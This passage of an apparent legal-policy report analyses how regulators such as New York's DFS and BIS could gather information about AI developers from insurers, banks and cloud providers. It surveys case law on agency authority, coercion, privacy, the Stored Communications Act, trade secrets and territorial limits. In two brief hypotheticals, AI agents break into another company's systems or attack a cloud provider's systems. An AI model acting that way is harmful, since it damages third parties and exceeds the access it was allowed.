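| Relevance | Strong, because the list shows how much the insurer could lose | Depends on the size of the policy and whether the insurer relied on the tests |

The question about tests has another weakness. If the insurer had to get the answer from the developer, DFS would in effect be investigating the developer through the insurer. A court could reasonably ask why DFS had not used the RAISE Act, which gives it limited powers to question developers directly.

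DFS could get some of the same information by asking about the insurer's conduct. For each policy on the list, it could ask the insurer to attach any safety test results it received before setting the price, and to explain how they affected the price or terms. That request concerns underwriting, which is plainly part of the insurer's business. It would produce less detail about the model, but an insurer that had sold $200 million of cover without seeing any test results would have to say so. DFS would have good reason to want to know that, whatever the tests would have shown.

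### The dispute over BIS's authority

An agency's authority is often the easiest of the three conditions to satisfy, but it is the main point in dispute for BIS's rule on remote access to advanced chips.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. A company in China that rents time on chips in Malaysia receives the results of a computation, but the chips stay in Malaysia. In 2009 advice quoted by WilmerHale, BIS reasoned that "the service of providing computational capacity" was not covered because the provider sent the user no commodity, software or technology.

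Members of both parties then tried to amend the statute. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, says that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. The House passed its version of the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access separately from exports, issue licences for it and impose penalties.

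The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a think tank that works on AI policy, supported the bill but argued that the Senate version defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly. BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, WilmerHale reports, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November 2026.

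BIS now says it already had the power. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of its existing controls. BIS also says its October 2023 rule, which restricted exports "for an entity" based in China, covered some rentals from the start. On this reading, a supplier needed a licence if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely.

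National Law Review points out that this makes the prohibition effectively retroactive. A supplier that relied on BIS's earlier advice could have been breaking the law for three years without knowing it, and BIS is encouraging companies in that position to report themselves.

BIS had taken a more cautious position as recently as May 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS said supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. That is a warning to investigate the customer, which is much weaker than a general ban.

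Courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not passed, because Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt. That weakens the critics' most obvious evidence, which is that BIS would hardly have needed the bill if it already had the power. BIS's stronger argument is about hardware, since the 2018 act counts a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, and BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them.

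This argument is strongest for new shipments, when a chip crosses a border and BIS can set conditions on its use. It is weaker when a data centre already owns its chips and takes on a Chinese customer, because no chips are shipped. BIS calls that change of use a transfer. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence for an existing data centre would lift.

A court would decide for itself what the 2018 act means, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the requirement that judges defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But a court may not rule soon, because Congress exempted BIS's export controls from the law that companies normally use to challenge agency rules. The first test may come when BIS tries to penalise a company and the company defends itself.

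This uncertainty is a practical problem for a regulator that wants to know who is using a lot of compute. Suppliers have to collect information about data centres' customer checks only because the rule makes those checks relevant to a licence. If a court struck down part of the rule, the duty to collect that information would probably end too.

### When questions become pressure on a customer

DFS's dispute with the NRA, a group that campaigns for gun rights, began in 2017 with an ordinary investigation into insurance that the NRA promoted to its members. The insurance covered some of their legal costs after a shooting. The insurers later admitted that parts of the programme broke New York law. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Soon afterwards, DFS's superintendent, Maria Vullo, met executives of Lloyd's of London.

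The NRA alleged that Vullo told Lloyd's she would go easy on its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's then told its underwriters to end all insurance related to the NRA, according to Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *Gun-speech case fails on qualified immunity* (2025). DFS also wrote to the insurers and banks it supervised, encouraging them to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA and similar groups.

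The two sides describe these events differently, though both accounts could be true. Cato Institute's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2025), which criticises Vullo, says that one company phoned an NRA official to apologise and explained that it feared reprisals from regulators. Georgetown Law's *National Rifle Association (NRA) v. Vullo*, by the legal clinic that helped defend her, says that she was investigating conduct that was admittedly unlawful.

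In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had a plausible free-speech claim under the First Amendment. Vullo was free to criticise the NRA and to punish violations of insurance law, but if the allegations were true, she had used her power over insurers to suppress the NRA's advocacy. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences.

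Vullo still won on remand because of "qualified immunity", which protects officials from paying damages unless the law was clearly established when they acted. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit held that the law in 2018 did not clearly cover regulatory action aimed at the "nonexpressive conduct" of third parties, in this case the sale of insurance. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) reports that the judges saw a "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against a business associate and infringing the NRA's own speech. The NRA (2025) petitioned the Supreme Court to hear the case again.

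That ruling protects Vullo from paying damages but does not approve what she allegedly did. After the 2024 decision, an official who did the same could hardly claim that the law was unclear. Immunity from damages also wouldn't stop a court from ordering an official to end the pressure.

The *Vullo* decision leaves regulators wide latitude to ask insurers about AI developers. Requesting a list of policies threatens nobody and is clearly useful for supervising insurers. Asking an insurer why it "continues" to cover a named developer would be riskier, because the wording suggests that DFS wants the coverage to end. Offering to overlook other violations if the insurer drops the developer would repeat the worst conduct alleged in the case.

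However, the decision protects speech, and most of the hazards developers create are not speech. A developer that lost its insurance because its AI agents had broken into another company's systems would have a weak claim. Its claim would be stronger if it had just campaigned against a state AI law and DFS then sent hostile questions only to that developer's insurers. AI developers do far more public campaigning than commodity traders like those in the Iran letters.

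DFS could reduce this risk by choosing developers according to a published criterion, such as registration under the RAISE Act, and asking the same questions about each one. The letter should state its solvency purpose and say that DFS is not asking anyone to end a business relationship. Officials should keep such questions out of private meetings about penalties.

### Can a confidential report be compelled speech?

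The First Amendment also limits what the government can make people say. Courts have applied this limit to confidential reports as well as to public statements, such as warning labels.

*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) is the closest case to a regulator asking a firm about its customers. California required charities to give its attorney general the names of their largest donors, in confidence. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it could deter people from joining others to support a cause. The state rarely used the lists in investigations and could have asked for them as needed. It had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms on its website.

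A developer could not easily use this argument, because buying liability insurance is not joining a cause. But the court objected to collecting names in bulk just because it was convenient to have them, and that is a good reason for a regulator to explain how it will use each item it asks for.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court went further in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required online businesses to write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give them to the attorney general on request. Although the reports would have stayed confidential, the court held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies form and state opinions about which content could harm children.

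Courts are much more lenient about requirements to report plain facts. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings to the SEC. The court of appeals in Washington treated the filing, which only the SEC would read, as an ordinary part of regulation.

An insurer's list of policies, limits and dates clearly resembles the list of holdings. An order to assess whether a policyholder's chatbot spreads dangerous ideas would resemble the reports in *NetChoice*. A request to explain how the insurer estimated its largest possible loss falls between the two. It calls for an opinion, but insurers already give regulators opinions about their finances, and an actuary's estimate has little to do with anyone's views. It is safer to ask for facts and existing documents, and to request opinions only about the insurer's own risks.

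### Does the Fourth Amendment protect the customer?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. When a regulator asks one company for records about another, both may have rights, but the company that receives the demand can establish its rights more easily.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city law that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand and arrest owners who refused. The Supreme Court struck the law down because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before facing punishment. The ruling protected the hotels but gave their guests no right to object.

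DFS should have little trouble satisfying *Patel*, because New York law already requires notice and a hearing before DFS fines an insurer. A law that made cloud providers show inspectors their customer logs on demand, with immediate penalties for refusing, would be much harder to defend.

#### Records that a customer has handed over

Customers have far less protection for business records that somebody else holds. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld laws that made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report large cash payments. The Court did not decide whether depositors could object to reports on domestic transactions, because none had shown they had made a reportable payment. Two justices in the majority warned that much broader reporting could invade privacy.

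Two years later, in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the court held that a depositor had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips that he had given to his bank. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, covers most of what an insurer or bank has on file about a developer, including application forms, loan agreements and payment records. The court had already said in *Morton Salt* that corporations do not have the same right to privacy as individuals.

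Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which restricts the federal government's access to bank records. But the act protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so it does not protect AI companies. It also does not apply to state regulators.

#### Records that are too revealing

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained a suspect's phone location records from his wireless carriers without a warrant, and the Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It said that subpoenas would still be enough to obtain records in the overwhelming majority of investigations.

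In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court extended that protection to the location records in the Virginia robbery case. The government argued that it had obtained only about two hours of data and that users had chosen to share the data with Google. The majority rejected both arguments. It said that location records are unusually revealing and that people reasonably regard them as their own even when a company stores them, as they do with "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars". The court also refused to accept that an order to produce documents can never be a search.

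WilmerHale thinks this reasoning could protect many other files stored in the cloud. The firm advises technology companies on government demands and filed a brief in the case supporting neither side. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the reasoning might even cover a person's Amazon purchases. But the majority left *Miller* in place, and the case was about an individual's movements, so it is unclear how much the ruling helps companies.

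The decision suggests separating the files that a developer stores with a cloud provider from the records that the provider creates to run its business. Developers regard their training code, model weights and test results as their own, and a regulator that tried to get them from the provider without a warrant would risk losing in court. Chip-hours and invoices are the provider's business records. Phone companies also create location records for their own use, but those records reveal people's private lives in a way that a count of H100 hours does not.

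A regulator that wants the stored files would do better to demand them from the developer. The developer would then know about the demand and could raise its own objections, and the ordinary test for administrative demands would apply.

According to the Supreme Court's opinion, Google received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it began storing location histories on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. Whatever Google's reasons, the change shows that a company can redesign a service so that it has nothing to hand over. A cloud provider might do the same if demands for customer records became frequent and its customers objected.

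### What the Stored Communications Act allows cloud providers to reveal

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars certain providers from voluntarily giving customer information to any federal, state or local government agency, so a cloud provider that wanted to help a regulator could not simply send it customer records. The Act is usually a bigger obstacle than the Fourth Amendment, because it covers business customers and routine records.

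The act applies to companies that offer the public either an "electronic communication service", such as email, or a "remote computing service" (computer storage or processing over a network). Renting out chips to the public fits the second definition well. The act does not cover a company that runs machines only for itself, so it would not stop Google from reporting how much compute its own researchers use. A data centre built for a single developer might also fall outside the act, since it arguably does not serve the public. The act does not cover insurers or banks when they sell policies or make loans.

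An agency can lift the bar with the right legal process, which depends on the type of information.

| What the provider holds | What an agency needs |
|---|---|
| The customer's name and address, start date, types of service used, session times and durations, network addresses, and means and source of payment | An administrative subpoena authorised by a federal or state statute |
| Other records about the customer | A warrant, or a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation |
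| The contents of stored files, such as code, training data and model weights | Usually a warrant |

The act also lets an agency obtain some stored files with a subpoena if it notifies the customer first. Providers would probably resist such a subpoena after *Chatrie*, and WilmerHale says that a statute already requires a warrant for stored content.

Chip-hours are a difficult case. A regulator with a subpoena could probably learn that a customer rented H100s from March to June and who paid for them. But the list of basic records does not clearly include how many chips the customer used, which the regulator needs to know to estimate the number of operations. If chip counts belong in the table's middle row, a regulator doing routine oversight could not get them, because it would have no criminal investigation to cite.

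Routine reporting would also be difficult. A state law requiring cloud providers to report their largest customers every month would conflict with the act, whose exceptions don't include a general reporting duty. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 might have conflicted with it too, because the bill would have given the attorney general cluster operators' customer records on request. It is also unclear whether an order under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act counts as an administrative subpoena.

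Several exceptions allow a provider to disclose records. It may do so if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. It may also do so with the customer's consent, or when necessary to protect its own rights or property. The last exception could apply if a customer's AI agent attacked the provider's systems.

Consent is the most promising exception for a regulator. Legislators could require large developers to authorise their cloud providers to report chip types, quantities and dates, perhaps as part of registering under the RAISE Act. The developer would know what the state would see, and the provider would not risk a lawsuit from its customer. Otherwise Congress would have to add an exception for large training runs, which would be tidier but probably slower.

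The act lets a provider give customer records, though not the contents of files, to anyone outside government, and BIS's rule happens to use this gap. Under the rule, a data centre shows its customer checks to its chip supplier, which must be able to pass them to BIS. The supplier is not the customer's cloud provider, so the act probably does not bar it from passing them on. A customer could still raise the original complaint about private informants, that the supplier is just collecting the records for the government.

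Heim and colleagues recognise the tension between confidentiality and oversight, and recommend that providers keep only high-level information about how customers use compute. A short list of chips and dates fits that recommendation better than a copy of a customer's logs.

### Trade secrets

A developer's test results, security weaknesses and plans for its next model can all be trade secrets, and so can an insurer's pricing. But secrecy is rarely grounds to refuse a regulator's lawful demand, and a confidentiality agreement between an insurer and its customer normally can't override one. The law mostly protects secrets by restricting what the regulator does with the information afterwards.

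In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The government may have to compensate a company if it promises to keep the company's data confidential and then discloses it. Federal officials can also face criminal charges for disclosing trade secrets without authority.

The trade-secret exemption from New York's Freedom of Information Law also covers other commercial information whose release would cause substantial competitive harm. A business can claim the exemption when it submits a record, and the agency must then warn the business before releasing the record. But when DFS questions an insurer, the insurer submits the record, so DFS could warn only the insurer, which may not care much about the secrets of a customer that has since left.

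DFS could solve much of this in its letter. It could tell the insurer to inform each policyholder the insurer names, unless notice would harm an investigation, and to mark whatever the policyholder considers secret. DFS could also put names in a separate annex and use code numbers in the main schedule, so that staff could share the totals without identifying anyone. It could avoid collecting some secrets at all, because to find out whether an insurer checks its customers' safety, DFS needs the date and subject of each test report and only occasionally the report itself.

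### Privileged documents

After an incident, a developer will usually ask its lawyers to investigate. Their advice is privileged, so the developer can generally refuse to reveal it, but it can lose that protection by sharing the advice with others, including its insurer. In *Ambac Assurance Corp. v. Countrywide Home Loans* (2016), New York's highest court held that companies with a common legal interest can share advice without losing the privilege only if they are in litigation or reasonably expect it. A memo sent to support an insurance application would often fail that test.

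If the insurer then gives a privileged document to DFS, people suing the developer may argue that they are entitled to it too. Most federal appeals courts have refused to let a company waive privilege for the government alone. Under federal law, a bank that gives privileged material to its supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else, but Section 308 has no such rule for insurers.

A regulator can mostly avoid privilege problems by asking for facts, which are not privileged just because someone told them to a lawyer. The date of an incident, the model involved and the systems affected are enough to compare an insurer's records with a developer's report. The letter should say that DFS is not asking to see legal advice, and let the insurer list any documents it is withholding. Otherwise, a cautious developer may tell its insurer less, leaving both the insurer and DFS worse informed.

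### Examination files

Bank supervisors' files have much stronger legal protection from disclosure than an insurer's reply to DFS under section 308. New York's Banking Law makes examination reports and related correspondence confidential, and the federal Freedom of Information Act exempts financial institutions' examination records from disclosure. Courts also recognise a privilege for examiners' opinions, but it does not normally cover facts, and a judge can override it.

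This is a reason for DFS to ask a state-chartered bank rather than an insurer when either could provide the same sensitive fact about a developer. DFS could ask insurers its most sensitive questions during an examination and keep the developers' names in the working papers and out of the report it must eventually file for public inspection.

This secrecy has one disadvantage for the customer. Banks generally may not reveal confidential supervisory information, which can include an examiner's questions, without the regulator's permission. A bank that gave an examiner the wrong figure for a developer's debts, or an outdated account of a security incident, might be unable to tell the developer, which would then have no chance to correct the error.

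## Limits of territory and of state power

A demand for information that respects everyone's rights can still fail in court if it concerns business that another country or the federal government is entitled to regulate. In the late 1990s, several US states ordered insurers to report on policies that related companies had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. The resulting lawsuits are the closest test so far of whether a state can use a local licence to learn about conduct abroad.

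### The Holocaust-era insurance cases

The Nazi government confiscated many Jewish families' life insurance policies. After the war, insurers often refused to pay on the rest, sometimes because the heirs had no death certificate. Heirs sued European companies in American courts in the 1990s. In 1998, several European insurers, the NAIC, Israel and Jewish organisations set up the International Commission on Holocaust Era Insurance Claims, a voluntary body that checked claims against insurers' files.

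California wanted more than voluntary checks, so its Holocaust Victim Insurance Relief Act of 1999 required every insurer doing business in the state to report policies in effect in Europe between 1920 and 1945. This included policies sold by related companies, even those that became related only later. Insurers had to give each policy's holder, beneficiary and status for a public register. California would suspend the licence of any insurer that failed to comply. According to *American Ins. Ass'n v. Garamendi*, a Department of Justice brief opposing the law, the duty applied even if neither the policyholder nor the beneficiary had ever lived in California.

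#### Florida's subpoenas

Florida had passed a similar law in 1998. The state's insurance commissioner used it to subpoena five licensed companies affiliated with Gerling, a German insurance group. None of the five had sold a policy to a Holocaust victim. The commissioner wanted the records of two affiliates in Cologne, including policies, cheques and financial statements covering 25 years. The five companies passed on reports that the German firms had volunteered, but said they had no control over the German firms' files.

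In *Gerling Global Reinsurance Corporation of America v. Gallagher* (2001), the Eleventh Circuit held that these demands violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Florida argued that it was only questioning companies that did business in Florida. The court replied that a state also needs "some minimal contact" with the subject it regulates. German companies had sold these policies in Germany, to people living there, under German law. The court relied on a 1930 case in which the Supreme Court had stopped Texas from rewriting a Mexican insurance policy on a Mexican risk.

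Florida also argued that it needed the information to judge whether the local insurers were solvent and of good character. This argument failed because the act's only stated purpose was to get Holocaust victims' claims paid, and the insurance department's lawyer had told the trial court much the same. The state also had no evidence that the German firms' old debts threatened the Florida companies. The court left open whether the commissioner could have investigated the affiliates under the state's ordinary examination powers.

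The commissioner cited *Morton Salt*, the 1950 case on agencies' power to demand reports. The Eleventh Circuit accepted that an agency may sometimes gather more information than a court could, but it did not accept that this power removes the need for a link to the state.

#### California's first victories

The insurers' challenge to California's law went better for the state at first. In *Gerling Global Reinsurance Corp. of America v. Low* (2001), the Ninth Circuit stressed that the law only sought information and did not control foreign insurers' conduct. The court found that Congress had implicitly encouraged such laws in 1998, when it asked for a report on foreign insurers' handling of Holocaust claims. It also noted that California had not singled out any country.

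The case went back to the trial judge to consider due process. He accepted the reporting duty itself, but ruled that California had to give an insurer a meaningful hearing before suspending its licence for failing to do something that might be impossible. The Ninth Circuit reversed him in *Gerling Global Reinsurance Corp. of America v. Low* (2002), holding that California could require a licensed insurer to disclose information held by a related company abroad.

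The two appeals courts therefore disagreed about what needs a link to the state. The Ninth Circuit was satisfied that California was regulating its own insurance industry, while the Eleventh Circuit also looked at the foreign insurance policies. A difference between the laws may explain part of this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Holocaust-era Insurance Claims*, the Californian trial judge pointed out that Florida also made local insurers pay valid claims. Florida's questions therefore looked more like a step towards regulating the German companies.

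#### The Supreme Court's 5–4 decision

In *American Ins. Ass'n v. Garamendi* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's law on a different ground, interference with the President's foreign policy. In 2000 the United States and Germany had agreed on a 10 billion Deutschmark foundation to compensate victims. The United States promised to tell its courts that the foundation should be the only remedy for claims against German companies, and to try to persuade the states to respect that.

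The agreement did not expressly override state laws, but Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, found a clear conflict because the President had consistently encouraged companies to disclose information and contribute money voluntarily, while California threatened their licences. Souter wrote that California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Opinions*. Federal officials had warned the state that its law would damage the claims commission and might derail the German agreement.

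Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, joined by Justices Stevens, Scalia and Thomas. She noted that the agreements with Germany, Austria and France did not mention public disclosure, which was all that California's law required. The German agreement stated that American policy interests were not in themselves a legal basis for dismissing a lawsuit. She would have required a clear federal statement about disclosure before striking down the law. Ramasastry (2003), in *A Recent Supreme Court Ruling Gives the Wrong Answer*, found her argument far more persuasive than the majority's.

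The dissent's argument about the text is stronger. But the majority's reasoning matters more to a regulator now, because under it even a request for information can conflict with foreign policy if it undermines a voluntary scheme. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court limited the reach of that reasoning by describing *Garamendi* and similar cases as a narrow group about agreements to settle civil claims.

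Lower courts have sometimes gone further. The Ninth Circuit (2012) struck down a California law that helped people of Armenian descent claim on life insurance issued in the Ottoman Empire. It found that the law intruded on foreign affairs, although no federal agreement dealt with those claims. A state law is therefore most at risk of being struck down when it takes a position on another country's history or government.

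The Supreme Court did not decide the due process question in *Garamendi*, so it did not settle the disagreement between the appeals courts. New York is in neither circuit, so DFS cannot be sure which approach a federal court there would take.

### New York's surviving law

New York passed its own Holocaust insurance law in 1998. The Congressional Research Service described it as very similar to California's and possibly open to the same challenge, but no court appears to have struck it down. Its reporting section remains in force as section 2705 of the New York Insurance Law, *Reports from insurers*.

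Like its counterparts, section 2705 calls for information about policies sold by other companies in the insurer's group, "whether a licensee or not", but its detailed requirements are less strict.

| Feature | California | Florida | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about policies | Each holder, beneficiary, address and status | Number, total value and claims | Number, total value and claims; names only on request and where other laws allow |
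| Insurer cannot answer | Suspension, unless the records no longer exist | Duty to find out "to the extent possible"; $1,000 a day for violations | Must explain why, and whether it may be able to answer later |
| Fate of the reporting duty | Supreme Court struck it down | Appeals court blocked it for foreign affiliates' policies | No ruling found |

The annual reports were due for ten years after the first, so they have probably ended. The law may have survived partly because insurers then had little reason to challenge it. Its survival is weak evidence that a similar law about AI would be constitutional, since it still compels disclosure about foreign affiliates.

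This New York law is more useful as a drafting model. Insurers must affirm under oath that their reports are "true and not misleading" and contain the most accurate information available. An insurer that knowingly or recklessly files a false certification faces a fine of at least $100,000 and a possible ban on new sales in New York for up to ten years. Penalizing recklessness closes a gap in section 308, because New York could fine an insurer that ignored obvious signs of error even if the officer who signed had not committed perjury.

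### Why no court stopped the Iran inquiry

In its 2013 letters, DFS also asked foreign companies about business done abroad, including some done by their affiliates. No court appears to have reviewed the letters, so nobody knows whether they would have survived a challenge.

The questions from New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) had two advantages over California's law. First, federal policy on Iran was itself tough, and federal law rewarded insurers for investigating their customers, which DFS's questions pushed them to do. Second, DFS was writing to reinsurers that wanted New York to recognise them. It said from the start that it was concerned about their ability to pay New York insurers, whereas Florida had made its solvency argument too late.

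State action can be unlawful even when it agrees with federal policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that punished companies for doing business with Burma, although the federal government was also imposing sanctions on Burma. Congress had left the President to decide how much pressure to apply, and Massachusetts had added more. DFS only asked questions, which is milder. But if it had withdrawn a reinsurer's certification over a trade the federal government had chosen to tolerate, the reinsurer could have made a similar argument.

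The reinsurers probably also had practical reasons not to sue. A lawsuit would have publicised their links to Iranian trade and antagonised a regulator that had just taken hundreds of millions of dollars from banks.

### Three demands about AI

Suppose an insurer licensed in New York has a sister company in London, and DFS wants to know about both companies' dealings with a developer in Paris.

**The New York insurer's own policies.** DFS asks the insurer to list every policy it has sold to an AI developer, including one with a $100 million limit for the Paris company. This demand should survive a territorial challenge even though the customer is foreign, because a New York insurer sold the policy and would have to pay any claim. Even the Eleventh Circuit accepted that a state may have a connection to the activities of its own insurers.

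**The London affiliate's policies.** DFS asks the New York insurer to list the policies its London sister company has sold to the developer. If DFS only wants to learn about the developer, the demand looks much like Florida's. The New York insurer may also be unable to get the files, because one sister company has no right to give orders to another. A parent company in New York could normally get them from its subsidiary.

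The position changes if the New York insurer shares the risk. Suppose the London company has sold the developer $200 million of cover, and the New York insurer has agreed to reinsure 30% of it. A full payout would cost the New York insurer $60 million. DFS could ask about the reinsurance contract as the New York insurer's own transaction, and about the London policy as far as it affects that $60 million. DFS should explain this reasoning in the letter, because a court may not accept an explanation that first appears in a lawsuit.

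New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) might ask a New York insurer which safety tests a Paris developer ran on an unreleased model. Neither the tests nor the model has an obvious link to New York. DFS would have a stronger legal basis using the RAISE Act if the developer offers a frontier model in New York, because the developer would have chosen to do business there. If it doesn't, a state regulator has almost no basis for demanding an answer from anyone.

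If DFS asked only about developers from one country, such as China, it could appear to be conducting its own foreign policy. Asking about every developer that meets the same technical threshold would reduce that risk.

A federal agency could probably go further than a state in the third case. FMG Law's *Beyond Minimum Contacts* explains that the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* ended the assumption that due process limits federal and state jurisdiction equally. *Fuld* concerned whether American courts could hear lawsuits against foreign defendants, not demands for information. But the Eleventh Circuit borrowed much of its test in the Florida case from that area of law, so the difference between federal and state limits could well apply to sworn reports too.

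### National banks

State power also has limits inside New York. In 2005 the state's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked several national banks for non-public information about their mortgage lending to find out whether they had discriminated against minority borrowers. The federal regulator of national banks and a banking trade group sued to stop him. They relied on the National Bank Act, which generally gives only federal authorities "visitorial powers" over national banks, meaning a supervisor's powers to inspect a bank and its books.

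In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state can sue a national bank for breaking a valid state law and use the court's ordinary procedures to get evidence, but cannot issue its own subpoenas to inspect the bank's records. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, explained that a state that sues has to file a proper claim, follow the rules on evidence and risk penalties for abusing them. The other four justices would have barred such lawsuits as well as the subpoenas.

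DFS therefore cannot demand sworn disclosures from a national bank about its loans to AI developers. The attorney general could sue the bank over a suspected violation of state law, but a lawsuit about mortgage discrimination, for example, would not entitle the state to see a loan agreement with Anthropic.

DFS may have another way to see the same loan agreement, because when several banks lend together, each has a copy. Goldman Sachs, one of the nine banks behind OpenAI's 2024 credit line, owns a bank with a New York charter. If Goldman lent through that bank, DFS could ask it for the agreement as part of ordinary supervision. DFS would not learn how much risk the national banks had kept, because lenders can sell their shares of a loan.

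### Federal efforts to displace state AI laws

The *Cuomo* case depended on a federal statute more than a century old. No comparable statute protects AI developers from state regulation, although the Trump administration has tried to get one. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. It directed the Commerce Department to identify such laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also made some federal broadband money depend on states' AI laws. Most relevant to disclosure, it directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

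An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general law displacing state AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission does not appear to have adopted a national standard. New York's RAISE Act is therefore still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The commission's authority over AI models would be doubtful anyway, because Congress created it to regulate communications.

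The Justice Department can also argue that a state is regulating business in other states. That argument became harder to make after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers outside California raised almost all of the pigs. The court rejected the idea that a state law is generally invalid just because it has practical effects beyond the state's borders.

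If Congress overrides state AI laws, states might still be able to question insurers after losing the power to question developers. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 protects state laws that regulate the business of insurance from federal statutes that do not specifically relate to insurance. A general ban on state AI laws might therefore block the RAISE Act but not section 308, so DFS could still ask insurers for their policies with AI developers.

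That protection has limits. The Ninth Circuit noted that "business of insurance" refers to the relationship between an insurer and its policyholder. The phrase clearly covers a policy's coverage limit but may not cover the developer's safety tests. Congress could also remove the protection by mentioning insurance in the new law. The 1945 act does not protect states from the President's foreign policy, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its account of *Garamendi*. If the United States agreed with other countries that developers would share safety information voluntarily and in confidence, a state that forced insurers to publish the same information could face a serious challenge.

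### When foreign law forbids an answer

Another country's law may forbid a company to answer a demand that American law allows. European privacy law was already a problem in the Holocaust cases. The Department of Justice explained that the claims commission's German procedures dealt with it by publishing only the names and birth years of policyholders believed to be victims, which was much less than California wanted.

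#### European data rules

Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an order from a foreign court or agency to hand over personal data is not enforceable in the EU unless an international agreement supports it. Without such an agreement, a company may send the data only if another part of the regulation allows the transfer. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

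The regulation protects information about people. An insurer in Paris could usually disclose that it had sold a €50 million policy to a company without revealing personal data, but a copy of a director's passport would contain such data. A regulator can avoid much of the difficulty by asking for companies' names, policy limits and dates, and not for information about employees or individual claimants.

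The EU's Data Act adds a similar rule for some non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Where no international agreement applies, a provider can comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system offers certain safeguards, such as court review. The rule most clearly protects customers' own files, but it may not cover the provider's invoices and chip-hour records, which a regulator would most want.

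#### Blocking and secrecy laws

Some countries go further and make certain disclosures a crime. A 1968 French law forbids anyone to give economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, unless a treaty or another law allows it. In 2007 France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had sought information from a former director of a French insurer for a lawsuit brought by California's insurance commissioner.

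Swiss law forbids people to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission, and gathering evidence can count as an official act. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese government's approval. Banking secrecy laws in countries such as Switzerland and Singapore protect customers' account information, though they usually allow disclosure if the customer consents.

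Such laws do not automatically excuse a company from producing evidence in an American court. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the French law did not prevent an American court from ordering a French company to produce evidence. A judge weighs factors such as the importance of the information, how specific the request is, where the information came from and whether there is another way to get it. A company can therefore face penalties in both countries.

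#### Data centres under the chip rule

The BIS rule on remote access to chips can put foreign data centres in this position, because it requires their American suppliers to ask the data centres about their customers.

If the data centre is in France, Article 48 would probably not apply to the supplier's questions, because a private company is asking them. The ordinary rules on sending personal data abroad would still apply. The French blocking law may not apply either if the answers are for a commercial sale rather than foreign proceedings, but that becomes harder to argue once BIS opens an investigation and asks the supplier to pass on what it learned.

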